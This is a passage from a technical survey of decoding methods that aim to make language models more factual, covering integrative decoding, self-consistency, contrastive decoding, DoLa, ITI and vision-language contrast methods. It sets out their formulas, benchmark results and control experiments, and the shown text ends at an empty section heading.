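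## Integrative decoding: using agreement among a model's own answers

In integrative decoding, a model answers the same question several times, then writes a final answer that draws on all the attempts. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) based the method, introduced in *Integrative Decoding*, on the premise that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, whereas details it invents change between attempts. The method doesn't need hidden states, a weaker model or labelled answers.

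### Agreement as a sign of truth

Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of an obscure scientist. If the model has learned the year, most samples will give it. If it hasn't, it will spread its probability over many plausible years, and five samples may give five different answers. For short answers, the usual way to exploit this is self-consistency, which picks the most common answer among the samples. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that the correct answer can win with only 20% of the samples if the wrong answers all differ.

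Much of the evidence for the premise comes from hallucination detection. Semantic entropy, one such detector, samples about ten answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and five groups of two give 1.61. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on trivia and science questions with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy separated wrong greedy answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, counting only errors where at least one of 15 samples differed in meaning from the greedy answer. The samples for these errors vary by definition, so the result mainly shows that samples varied much less when the greedy answer was correct.

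The premise also seems to hold for longer texts. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines five sampled biographies and declines to answer when they share too little. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 68% of the claims in the samples were correct on average, but only 31% were correct when the method declined.

Agreement is still only a proxy for truth. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency, not correctness.

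### How the samples choose each token

A vote doesn't work for a biography, because no two samples will match word for word. Integrative decoding combines the samples one token at a time instead:

1. Sample k answers, r₁ to r_k, to the prompt x. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7.
2. For each sample, build a new prompt that contains the question, the sampled answer and the question again, with an instruction such as "answer this question again".
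3. Run all k prompts in parallel to get k next-token distributions.
4. Add up each token's log-probabilities across the prompts and choose the token with the highest total.
5. Append that token to every prompt, and repeat from step 3 until the answer is complete.

The next token is therefore

yₜ = argmaxᵥ Σⱼ log p(v | x, rⱼ, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For the capital of British Columbia, suppose that one sampled answer says Victoria and the other says Vancouver. With invented probabilities, the two prompts might combine as follows:

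| Token | Prompt containing "Victoria" | Prompt containing "Vancouver" | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 0.80 | 0.35 | −1.27 |
| Vancouver | 0.15 | 0.60 | −2.41 |
| Toronto | 0.05 | 0.05 | −5.99 |

A vote would be tied, but integrative decoding picks Victoria because the model still gives it a fair probability after reading the wrong answer.

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a very low probability under one prompt can almost rule out a token. Suppose Victoria has a probability of 0.90 under the first prompt and 0.01 under the second, while Vancouver has 0.08 and 0.70. Victoria has the higher average (0.455 to 0.39), but Vancouver wins because it has the higher product (0.056 to 0.009). Unlike contrastive decoding, integrative decoding needs no plausibility constraint, since a token must be fairly probable under every prompt to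 win.

Ideally, the method would check every claim in the new answer against every sample, but that would take a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues avoid it by assuming that a model with an answer in its prompt is more likely to generate text that agrees with that answer. Their measurements support this, though the effect is modest. On a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with the samples, the final answers scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher than an ordinary sampled answer.

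### Scoring long answers claim by claim

FActScore and LongFact score a long answer claim by claim. A language model extracts the claims, and a judge model checks each one. For example, "Harry was born in London in 1980" contains one claim about the place and one about the year.

The share of true claims is easy to raise by writing less, so LongFact also rewards their number. With P as the share, the main score is

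R@128 = true claims / 128

F1@128 = 2 · P · R@128 / (P + R@128)

An answer with 10 claims, all true, has a perfect P but an F1@128 of only 0.14, while an answer with 90 true claims out of 100 has an F1@128 of 0.79.

The scores depend heavily on how the text is split into claims. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a sentence about a music producer becomes nine claims, three of which are that Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift are artists. If everything the sentence said about the producer were false, a third of its claims would still count as true.

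In the LongFact test, GPT-4 judged each claim without a reference text, so those scores measure agreement with what GPT-4 had learned. For Biographies, which asks for five achievements of a computer scientist, GPT-4 had information from Wikipedia.

### The developers' results

Cheng and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each cell shows the greedy decoding score followed by the integrative decoding score. The TruthfulQA score is the product of the truthful and informative percentages.

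| Model | TruthfulQA | Biographies, correct | LongFact, true claims | LongFact, F1@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9 → 55.3 | 16.2 → 17.3 | 88.1 → 89.0 | 80.5 → 82.1 |
| Llama 3 | 51.6 → 62.8 | 26.6 → 42.0 | 90.0 → 92.2 | 78.8 → 83.6 |
| Mistral | 74.7 → 78.4 | 18.6 → 22.6 | 91.2 → 91.8 | 72.2 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2 | 54.7 → 59.4 | 29.1 → 35.5 | 90.0 → 91.7 | 69.1 → 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 67.1 → 76.3 | 37.2 → 52.4 | 95.7 → 97.1 | 71.9 → 80.4 |
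| GLM-4 | 57.2 → 64.5 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 87.2 → 89.2 | 72.5 → 75.9 |

The paper's headline gains of 11.2 points on TruthfulQA, 15.4 on Biographies and 8.5 on LongFact are the largest among the six models. The average gains are 7.1, 8.3 and 4.9. Every model improved on every test, and the share of informative answers on TruthfulQA hardly fell for any model, so refusals can't explain the gains there.

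The LongFact gain comes mainly from longer answers. Gemma 2 went from about 75 true claims per answer to about 89, which accounts for nearly all of its 8.5-point gain. The share of claims that were true rose by only 1.4 points. Writing more without making more mistakes is an improvement, but a different one from removing false claims.

One example from Biographies shows how the method can remove false statements. Asked about the software engineer David Parnas, Qwen with greedy decoding listed five contributions, three of them false, including a "causality criterion" for software modules. Integrative decoding kept themes that recurred in the samples, such as "information hiding", and all five of its statements were correct. However, some were vaguer than those from greedy decoding, such as one about the importance of clear structure in software. Vague statements are more likely to recur across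 samples, and it is harder for a judge to find errors in them.

Human graders checked Llama 3's answers to 128 TruthfulQA questions. They marked 65.6% of the answers from integrative decoding as truthful, compared with 64.1% for the best competing method, in which the model reflects on its samples and writes a new answer. The difference is two questions. The graders did not assess greedy decoding.

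### More samples, at a price

Scores on Biographies rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples between 1 and 16, so each doubling of the samples raised scores by about the same amount. With one sample, a new answer has only one earlier answer to agree with, so the rise suggests that agreement among answers helps beyond giving the model a second attempt.

Samples from one model tend to share errors, which limits how much new information each one adds. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) borrows a formula from survey statistics to describe this. If the successes and failures of n attempts have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth only

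n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.2, four samples are worth 2.5 and sixteen are worth 4, and no number of samples is worth more than 5.

Integrative decoding is much slower than the layer-based methods. Cheng and colleagues found that with four samples, it took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. The model has to write four answers and then run four prompts to produce the final one, so it computes about eight tokens for each token of output, and the prompts are also longer.

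*Decoding Memories* (2025) avoids some of this work by reusing computations when samples begin with the same words, which made sampling for hallucination detection up to three times faster. *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) avoids repeated sampling altogether by adjusting the logits with stored predictions from as few as ten annotated examples. The paper does not compare this method with integrative decoding.

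### When every sample repeats the same falsehood

If a model has learned a falsehood or strongly prefers a wrong answer, its samples will agree on the error and integrative decoding will reinforce it. In the Volvo B58 example, the model gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, so "Volvo" has only about an 18% chance of appearing even once in 16 samples. Most of the prompts would contain "BMW" instead.

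Extra samples can make a model less accurate under majority voting. If a model gives the wrong answer "Vancouver" 60% of the time and the correct answer "Victoria" 40% of the time, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 15 samples is right only 21% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most of the hard science problems it tested.

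Cheng and colleagues don't report how their method does on questions where all the samples repeat the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues measured how common such errors are by looking for wrong greedy answers that matched all 15 samples in meaning. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Agreement can therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' mistakes on short questions. On repeated errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse, as expected when wrong answers are as consistent as correct ones.

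This seems to conflict with another result from Cheng and colleagues, in which gains on Biographies generally grew with model size. But the tasks differ. Listing achievements, as in Biographies, gives a model many chances to add a false detail, and a larger model also has more true details for its samples to agree on.

Samples can disagree without any of them being correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a majority vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases.

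### A less favourable re-run

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, used integrative decoding with four samples as a baseline for their own method. Each cell again gives greedy decoding first:

| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.2 → 40.9 | 64.8 → 59.3 | 36.6 → 33.1 | 24.2 → 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.6 → 41.9 | 72.4 → 77.0 | 39.6 → 38.5 | 81.4 → 73.1 |
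| Gemma 2 2B | 45.5 → 46.5 | 54.0 → 41.7 | 23.0 → 19.0 | 60.9 → 48.3 |

Only one of the six scores for ordinary recall improved. The losses on the GSM8K mathematics problems may occur because the samples solve a problem in different ways, and combining them token by token mixes their steps.

For Llama 3, the share of truthful answers fell by 1.7 points, whereas Cheng and colleagues had reported a rise of 10.0. Cheng's group had chosen the number of samples on a separate half of the questions, allowing up to 16, so four may have been too few. The two studies also used different judges, and Sun found that changing only the judge could lower the score of the same greedy answers from 61.1% to 39.4%. Chang and colleagues had a reason to want a weak baseline, but their results suggest that the original gains don't carry over reliably to short factual questions.

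### Other ways to use agreement

Some later methods select or assemble text from the samples instead of generating a new answer from their combined predictions. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) trains a few special tokens whose embeddings summarise each answer, then picks the answer closest in meaning to the others. The selection adds at most 0.9% to standard decoding time, but the model still has to generate the samples. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) also compares embeddings, and its accuracy on mathematics problems increased with the number of samples, much as the accuracy of majority voting does.

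Ghosh and colleagues align the words of five samples, use another language model to group passages with the same meaning, and keep only text that enough samples share. This also helps a model decline questions that have no true answer. Llama 3.3 70B attempted to answer 62% of questions with false premises on average, but only 27% when the method required half the samples to agree.

None of these methods can detect a falsehood that every sample contains, but a different model might. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 repeated an error in all its samples, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore combined a probe on the answering model's hidden states with a probe on a second model's hidden states. When the probes were trained on a different dataset from the one used for testing, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.05 to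 0.10.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models to choose among 12 candidate answers from one model. This method beat using agreement among that model's own answers by 0.5 to 20 points on all seven benchmarks, although the benchmarks tested reasoning more than factual recall.

Chang and colleagues' own method uses a larger model from the same family to check the text every few tokens. If the larger model assigns the text a much lower probability than the answering model does, the method tries other tokens. This raised Llama 3's TriviaQA score from 72.4% to 80.8%, but the comparison doesn't include the score of the 70-billion-parameter checking model answering alone. The improvement may therefore come from knowledge in the larger model rather than latent knowledge in the smaller one.

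## What the methods share, and whether the contrast does the work

DoLa, SLED and most related methods add a correction to the model's own score for each token. ITI and integrative decoding change the scores in other ways, but their effects can be described in the same form. Writing the methods this way makes them easier to compare and suggests a test of whether the correction carries factual information. The test is to remove the correction, or replace it with a constant or random noise, while keeping everything else the same, and measure how much of the gain remains.

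### The common form

The new score of a token x is

new score(x) = ℓ(x) + λ · c(x)

where ℓ(x) is the model's logit, c(x) is the correction and λ is the contrast strength. The logarithm of the token's probability, log p(x), can replace the logit, since the two differ by the same amount for every token.

| Method | Correction c(x) | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | log p(x) − log p_amateur(x) | unlimited |
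| DoLa | log p(x) − log p_early(x) | unlimited |
| ICD | log p(x) − log p_hallucinating(x) | 1 / (w − 1) |
| DeCoRe | log p(x) − log p_masked(x) | fixed, or the entropy of p |
| SLED | (latent probability − p(x)) / τ | the evolution rate |
| Integrative decoding | average change in log p(x) when the prompt includes a sampled answer | 1 |

Dividing ICD's formula, w · log p − log p_hallucinating, by w − 1 gives λ and doesn't change the ranking. As w falls towards 1, λ grows without limit. Contrastive decoding and DoLa correspond to w = 1, where the score is only the difference between the two log probabilities.

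This difference is a pure log-ratio, and it does not account for how the model ranks the tokens that pass the plausibility constraint. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.60 and another 0.07, while the weaker distribution gives them 0.50 and 0.05. Both pass the threshold of 0.06. Their ratios are 1.2 and 1.4, so contrastive decoding and DoLa pick the second token, although the first is almost nine times as likely under the model. A method that keeps the model's logit would need a λ of about 14 to make the same choice. In contrastive decoding and DoLa, only the plausibility constraint limits how low the chosen token can be in the model's ranking.

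Methods that extend a trend across layers, such as DeLTa and the one from Das and colleagues, are closely related to contrastive methods. With only two layers, extending the line beyond the final layer gives ℓ_final + λ(ℓ_final − ℓ_early), which is a contrast with the early layer at a limited strength. With more layers, the fitted line depends on all of them, so the result can differ from that of a contrast.

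ITI changes the activations before the model computes the logits, so it has no separate correction at the logits. If it added its shift v to the hidden state h just before the output head W, with no normalisation step in between, the logits would be W(h + v) = Wh + Wv. The correction Wv would be the same for every question, so it might always favour "no", for example. ITI acts earlier, so the later layers can make the effect depend on the question, and doubling the shift need not double the effect.

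Integrative decoding gets its correction from other prompts, which contain sampled answers. Cheng and colleagues start from a score for whole answers that adds a measure of truthfulness to the log-probability, and they use agreement with the samples as that measure. The average log-probability across these prompts equals the model's ordinary log-probability plus the average change the samples cause.

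### What each method needs

| Method | Source of the correction | Access | Labels or training | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | A smaller model | Token probabilities from both models | None | One pass through the smaller model |
| ICD | A copy trained to hallucinate | Model weights, to make the copy | False examples and fine-tuning | About double |
| DeCoRe | The same model without its retrieval heads | Attention heads | One search for the heads | About double |
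| DoLa | One early layer | Hidden states | Labelled questions to choose the layer range | 1–8% in the original tests, 2–56% in a later one |
| PruneCD | The same model with some layers removed | Individual layers | Selection of the layers to remove | Speed comparable to greedy decoding |
| SLED | The change from many early layers to the final one | Hidden states | Tuning of λ and k | About 4% more time than DoLa |
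| DESCAPE | The same model without some feed-forward parts | Hidden states | Questions with known answers, and a small trained network | About 10% |
| ITI | The difference between activations on true and false answers | Activations | Labelled true and false answers | Almost none |
| Integrative decoding | The model's own sampled answers | Token probabilities | Choice of the number of samples | 11 times as long with four samples |

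Only contrastive decoding and integrative decoding work without access to the model's internals. Integrative decoding is by far the slowest method. ITI takes the least compute to run but needs the most data labelled for truthfulness. Yu and colleagues measured PruneCD's speed on free-form TruthfulQA answers.

### Tests on models that read images

Much of the direct evidence on what a contrast contributes comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often name objects that are not in them. Contrastive methods for these models run the same model on a normal and a degraded input and combine the results in the common form, usually with λ at 1 and a plausibility threshold of 0.1. To degrade the input, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps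 only the parts of the image that the model attends to least. People have labelled the objects in the test images, so researchers can check whether each correction favours an object that is there.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested these methods on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" half the time. With greedy decoding, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 model gave these results on two parts of the benchmark:

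| Measure | Greedy decoding | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on COCO | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| "Yes" answers on COCO | 39.2 | 46.4 | 42.3 |
| Accuracy on GQA | 80.9 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| "Yes" answers on GQA | 54.0 | 63.3 | 57.8 |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often. This helped on the COCO questions, where it had answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often. The shift occurred because the model mostly answered "no" when given a noisy image, so subtracting that prediction favoured "yes".

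Yin and colleagues then built sham methods that couldn't correct a hallucination. One switched the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. It scored higher than VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of COCO questions.

The plausibility constraint can also raise scores by itself when the model samples its answers. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling would choose "yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint's cutoff is a tenth of the highest probability, here 9.12%, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding.

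Yin and colleagues' figures suggest that the constraint accounts for much of the contrastive methods' gains over sampling, but they don't support the paper's claim that it accounts for nearly all of them. On the GQA questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 and was ahead in all nine comparisons. On average, the constraint reproduced about 70% of VCD's gain. VCD's tendency to produce "yes" answers might explain some of the rest, but this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

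### Does the correction detect hallucinations?

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* compares the correction on hallucinated and correct answers. The researchers gave LLaVA 9,000 POPE questions and kept the ones it answered "yes". A useful correction should lower the score of "yes" more when the object is absent. VCD's change to this score separated 257 hallucinated answers from 3,453 correct ones with an AUC of 0.523, which is indistinguishable from chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes".

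VCD failed to use information that the model had. From layer 8 onwards, a linear probe could detect whether the object was present. But the model still represented this information when it received the degraded input, so subtracting one prediction from the other largely cancelled it. Contrastive decoding on text has a similar problem when the amateur model also assigns a high probability to the correct answer.

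To check that their test could detect a useful correction, the researchers added an artificial one that did target hallucinations. The test detected this correction even when it was 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' shifts. The researchers also replaced the methods' corrections with a constant added to the score of "yes" on every question. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods.

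The results for the other two methods are less clear-cut. Instruction contrastive decoding had an AUC of 0.639, but its corrections were too small to change most answers. SID had an AUC of 0.691, which the researchers discount because SID made "yes" more likely whether or not the object was present. But it raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.11 when the object was present and 1.61 when it was absent. That difference favours correct answers, and a stricter cut-off for "yes" might be able to use it.

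The researchers also report that hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's correction. That figure is low partly because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinated. If half had been, an AUC of 0.691 would mean that hallucination explained roughly 11% of the variation, assuming normally distributed corrections. SID's correction therefore seems to contain some information about the image, unlike VCD's.

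### Constraint-only and noise controls

The same researchers tested image captioning with the constraint but no contrast. They applied the same constraint when sampling captions with VCD and SID. The table shows the percentage of 500 captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
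| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best with every model. For Qwen and InternVL, the constraint alone produced more than 90% of the improvement from sampling to greedy decoding, and for LLaVA it produced just over half. Adding a contrast lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was SID with LLaVA, which scored 1.6 points higher than the constraint alone, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score (about 2.2 points).

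On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions about images, the constraint accounted for less of the gain. It raised LLaVA's score only from 56.1 to 56.7, while greedy decoding reached 62.1. But this test had just 60 questions and one judge model.

In another control, the researchers kept the constraint but replaced the correction with random noise of the same average size and spread. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the figure was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself.

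The noise control is nearly the same as sampling with the constraint alone, so it shows mainly that VCD did worse than almost no correction, not that random noise improves captions. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.28 to each logit and choosing the token with the highest result. The noise matched to VCD had a standard deviation of 0.38, which would raise the total only to about 1.34 even if every token received its own random draw.

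### When the contrast favours the right object

A correction can help even if it raises the score of a hallucinated object, as long as it raises the score of the real object more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured this difference directly by making multiple-choice questions from 2,000 images and comparing the corrections for objects that were and weren't in each image. They used the logits before applying the plausibility constraint, so the constraint couldn't affect the measurement.

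The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, on questions with one correct object and four wrong ones. AvisC, another contrastive method, alters how the model represents the image internally. The last column shows how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong at λ = 1.

| Method | Correction favours the real object | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Accuracy, λ = 3 | Corrected / spoiled |
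|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% | – |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 / 100 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 / 8 |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 / 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 / 15 |

This agrees with the other evidence against VCD but conflicts with the general claim that contrasts are useless. Strengthening the contrast helped the two methods whose corrections nearly always favoured the real object and hurt the other two. However, the result for instruction contrastive decoding doesn't hold across models. With the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, its correction favoured the real object in only 5.6% of cases, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC's correction favoured the real object in at least 92% of cases for all four models tested.

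The accuracy figures come from sampled answers, so they may overstate how much the contrast corrects. If the real object leads a single rival by 1 logit, sampling picks it 73% of the time. AvisC's average correction of 3.25 logits would raise this to nearly 99%, but greedy decoding would pick the real object without any correction.

The rate at which a correction favours the real object has a related weakness. If the degraded input made all the options equally likely, the correction would just repeat the model's own preferences, favouring the real object whenever the model already did. Comparing these methods with greedy decoding on the same questions would show how much the correction adds.

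### What carries over to text

The explanation based on sampling doesn't work for DoLa's main free-form results. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K, both with and without DoLa. The most probable token always passes the constraint, so adding the constraint alone to greedy decoding changes nothing. The ordinary baseline was already the constraint-only control. (The repetition penalty is a separate problem, because only DoLa's answers included it.)

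In the chatbot comparison that GPT-4 graded, Chuang and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so removing improbable tokens may still have helped DoLa, regardless of the contrast.

Moving closer to greedy decoding also doesn't explain the original success of contrastive decoding in writing long texts. Greedy decoding did very badly there because it repeated itself, so moving closer to it would have made the text worse. On Wikipedia passages, using the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, Li and colleagues measured a MAUVE score of 0.08 for greedy decoding and 0.91 for contrastive decoding.

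In text, a closer parallel to the bias towards "yes" is the extra refusals that contrastive decoding caused in the LLaMA models. These raised truthfulness much as extra "yes" answers raised accuracy on POPE. A sham method for TruthfulQA could add a fixed amount to the logits of "No" or "I have no comment" at the start of each answer. If the sham gained as much as the method being tested, that method's gain wouldn't be evidence of better recall.

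Chen and colleagues found another indirect effect that could matter for text. The contrastive methods made captions more descriptive, and more descriptive openings led to more errors later. In a controlled test, adding descriptive words but no new objects to the start of a caption raised the share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the image from 20% to about 32%. So a contrast can change the facts in an answer by changing its style, and this is hard to detect from a final score.

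In DoLa's multiple-choice results, however, the constraint changes the scores even without sampling. Chuang and colleagues gave a score of −1000 to every token below the threshold. The next table applies this rule to invented answers without any contrast, assuming that only the false answer's third token falls below the threshold.

| Answer | Log-probabilities of its tokens | Ordinary total | Total with the constraint only |
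|---|---|---|---|
| False | −0.5, −0.7, −5.0, −0.6 | −6.8 | −1001.8 |
| True | −1.5, −1.6, −1.4, −1.2, −1.3, −1.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Ordinary scoring ranks the false answer higher, but the constraint reverses the result because the false answer contains one unlikely word. It would reject a true answer for the same reason, so whether it raises or lowers the overall score depends on how the benchmark's answers are worded.

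A fair control would apply the same constraint but score each answer with the model's own log-probabilities for the tokens that pass. Chuang and colleagues tested ordinary scoring, contrastive decoding and ITI as baselines, but none of these isolates the effect of the constraint.

Later results on Llama 3.1 8B may come close to such a control by accident. Yu and colleagues found that this model's early predictions were almost uniform, so subtracting them adds little to the effect of the constraint. If the predictions were equally flat when Sakai and colleagues measured DoLa's four-point gain on MC1, most of that gain didn't come from facts in the early layers.

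Answer length could also have contributed if the scoring left out the final softmax. Subtracting a uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens adds 11.76 to the score of every token that passes, so an answer with six such tokens would gain 23.5 more than one with four.

### Controls on text models

None of Sun's six controls for comparing decoding methods isolates the constraint or replaces the correction with noise. But Sun did try top-p sampling, which also removes improbable tokens. Llama 3 8B answered 61 of 100 TruthfulQA questions truthfully and informatively with top-p sampling at p = 0.5, and 59 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding made captions more accurate, but this two-question difference gives no sign that it also makes answers more truthful.

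Some earlier experiments also replaced or removed the correction. When DoLa's chosen layers were replaced with random ones, FACTOR scores mostly fell below those of ordinary decoding, so DoLa's gains on FACTOR depend on what it subtracts. In a pilot test of DESCAPE on biographies, however, most of the gain remained when Ryu and colleagues switched off its penalty and bonus.

A direct noise control on text-only models comes from Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*. They studied looped language models, which pass the hidden state through the same layers several times before choosing a token. LoopCD contrasts the prediction after the final pass with one from an earlier pass:

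score(x) = log p_final(x) − 0.3 · log p_earlier(x)

In the common form, this setting gives a λ of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so the model's own ranking still counts. For the control, they added random noise to the final hidden states and subtracted the resulting prediction instead. Each cell shows greedy decoding, the noise contrast and LoopCD, in that order:

| Test | Huginn | Ouro 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
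| GSM8K | 33.2 / 33.4 / 36.6 | 78.7 / 77.0 / 81.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 24.4 / 23.8 / 30.5 | 69.5 / 72.0 / 74.4 |
| StrategyQA | 54.0 / 53.1 / 55.2 | 64.0 / 64.7 / 66.8 |

Across the 18 reported tests, the noise contrast raised nine scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged. LoopCD beat it on 17. The researchers tuned both methods the same way and reported the best setting of each, so tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. The choice of which pass to subtract also mattered. With Huginn, which makes 32 passes, subtracting the eighth gave 36.4% on GSM8K at a strength of 0.3, but subtracting the twentieth gave 32.9%, slightly below greedy decoding.

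This is good evidence that a contrast within a text model can do more than add noise. It is weaker evidence about factual recall, because most of the tests involved mathematics or programming. The closest test of recall was StrategyQA, whose questions require combining facts, and LoopCD beat the noise contrast there by 2.1 points in both models. But an earlier pass through the same layers may be a better comparison than an early layer in an ordinary transformer, where the later layers have different weights and haven't yet processed the hidden state.

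## Controlled comparisons on instruction-tuned models

The largest gains reported for DoLa and ITI come from base models or from lightly tuned ones such as Alpaca. Most people now use models with much more extensive instruction tuning, which already avoid many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Sun tested how much decoding methods still help such models. The study covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three benchmarks (TruthfulQA, HaluEval QA and TriviaQA), though not every combination of them. It uses six controls:

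1. Train any learned method on questions that don't appear in the test.
2. Score the same answers with several judge models.
3. Compare each method with simple changes to temperature and top-p.
4. Check whether refusals or answer length explain a gain.
5. Give a confidence interval for the difference from greedy decoding on the same questions.
6. Repeat the evaluation to see how much the score varies by chance.

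### Results on Llama 3 8B

The main comparison used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on free-form TruthfulQA questions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The scores are the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. The number of questions varies, so each row has its own greedy score:

| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 61.0 | +2.0 |
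| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| ITI, best of four strengths | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |

None of the established decoding methods beat greedy decoding, and lowering the temperature to 0.3 did slightly better than all of them. But this lead is probably noise, since it halved on the full benchmark, where the 95% interval ran from −1.5 to +3.5 points.

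The deficits of DoLa, contrastive decoding and ITI are just as uncertain, since each is a difference of only two questions. On the full benchmark, the judge gave TRACE-LD and greedy decoding different verdicts on 160 of the 817 questions, about 20%. If DoLa changed verdicts equally often, the 95% interval for its difference from greedy decoding on 200 questions would be roughly −7 to +5 points. DoLa's result is therefore consistent with a small gain, but not with one as large as the 12 to 17 points that Chuang and colleagues reported for base models.

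DoLa also had an advantage here, because Sun picked the best of its seven settings on the test questions. Three settings chose the early layer dynamically from different parts of the model, one chose from every fourth layer, and three used a fixed layer. All seven scored between 58% and 60%.

In contrastive decoding, a stronger contrast mainly made answers more cautious. Raising the contrast strength from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the share of informative answers from 76% to 42%, while truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Most of these settings were tested on only 50 questions, so the 66% isn't comparable with the greedy score in the table.

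TRACE-LD, a small trained network that adjusts the logits, changed about 15% of the tokens. Just over half of those changes were to function words, which means much of its effect was on wording. It also lowered accuracy on HaluEval QA by 5.8 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

An earlier version of TRACE-LD gained 7.5 points, but its training data overlapped with 27% of the test questions. The overlap could explain the gain, although a simpler adapter did not benefit from it in a separate experiment. The two TRACE-LD runs also generated their answers differently, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

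The study has several limits. A single researcher ran it and reimplemented DoLa and ITI, because DoLa's official code doesn't support Llama 3. The study tested ITI strengths only up to 5, whereas the original experiments used 15, although the two scales may not match exactly. The results for DoLa, contrastive decoding and ITI come from one model and at most 200 questions, and the study didn't test SLED. The incomplete records for Qwen2.5 7B show TRACE-LD at 80.0% on TruthfulQA and greedy decoding at 76.1%, but Sun couldn't verify that both scores cover the same questions.

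### Prompting as an alternative

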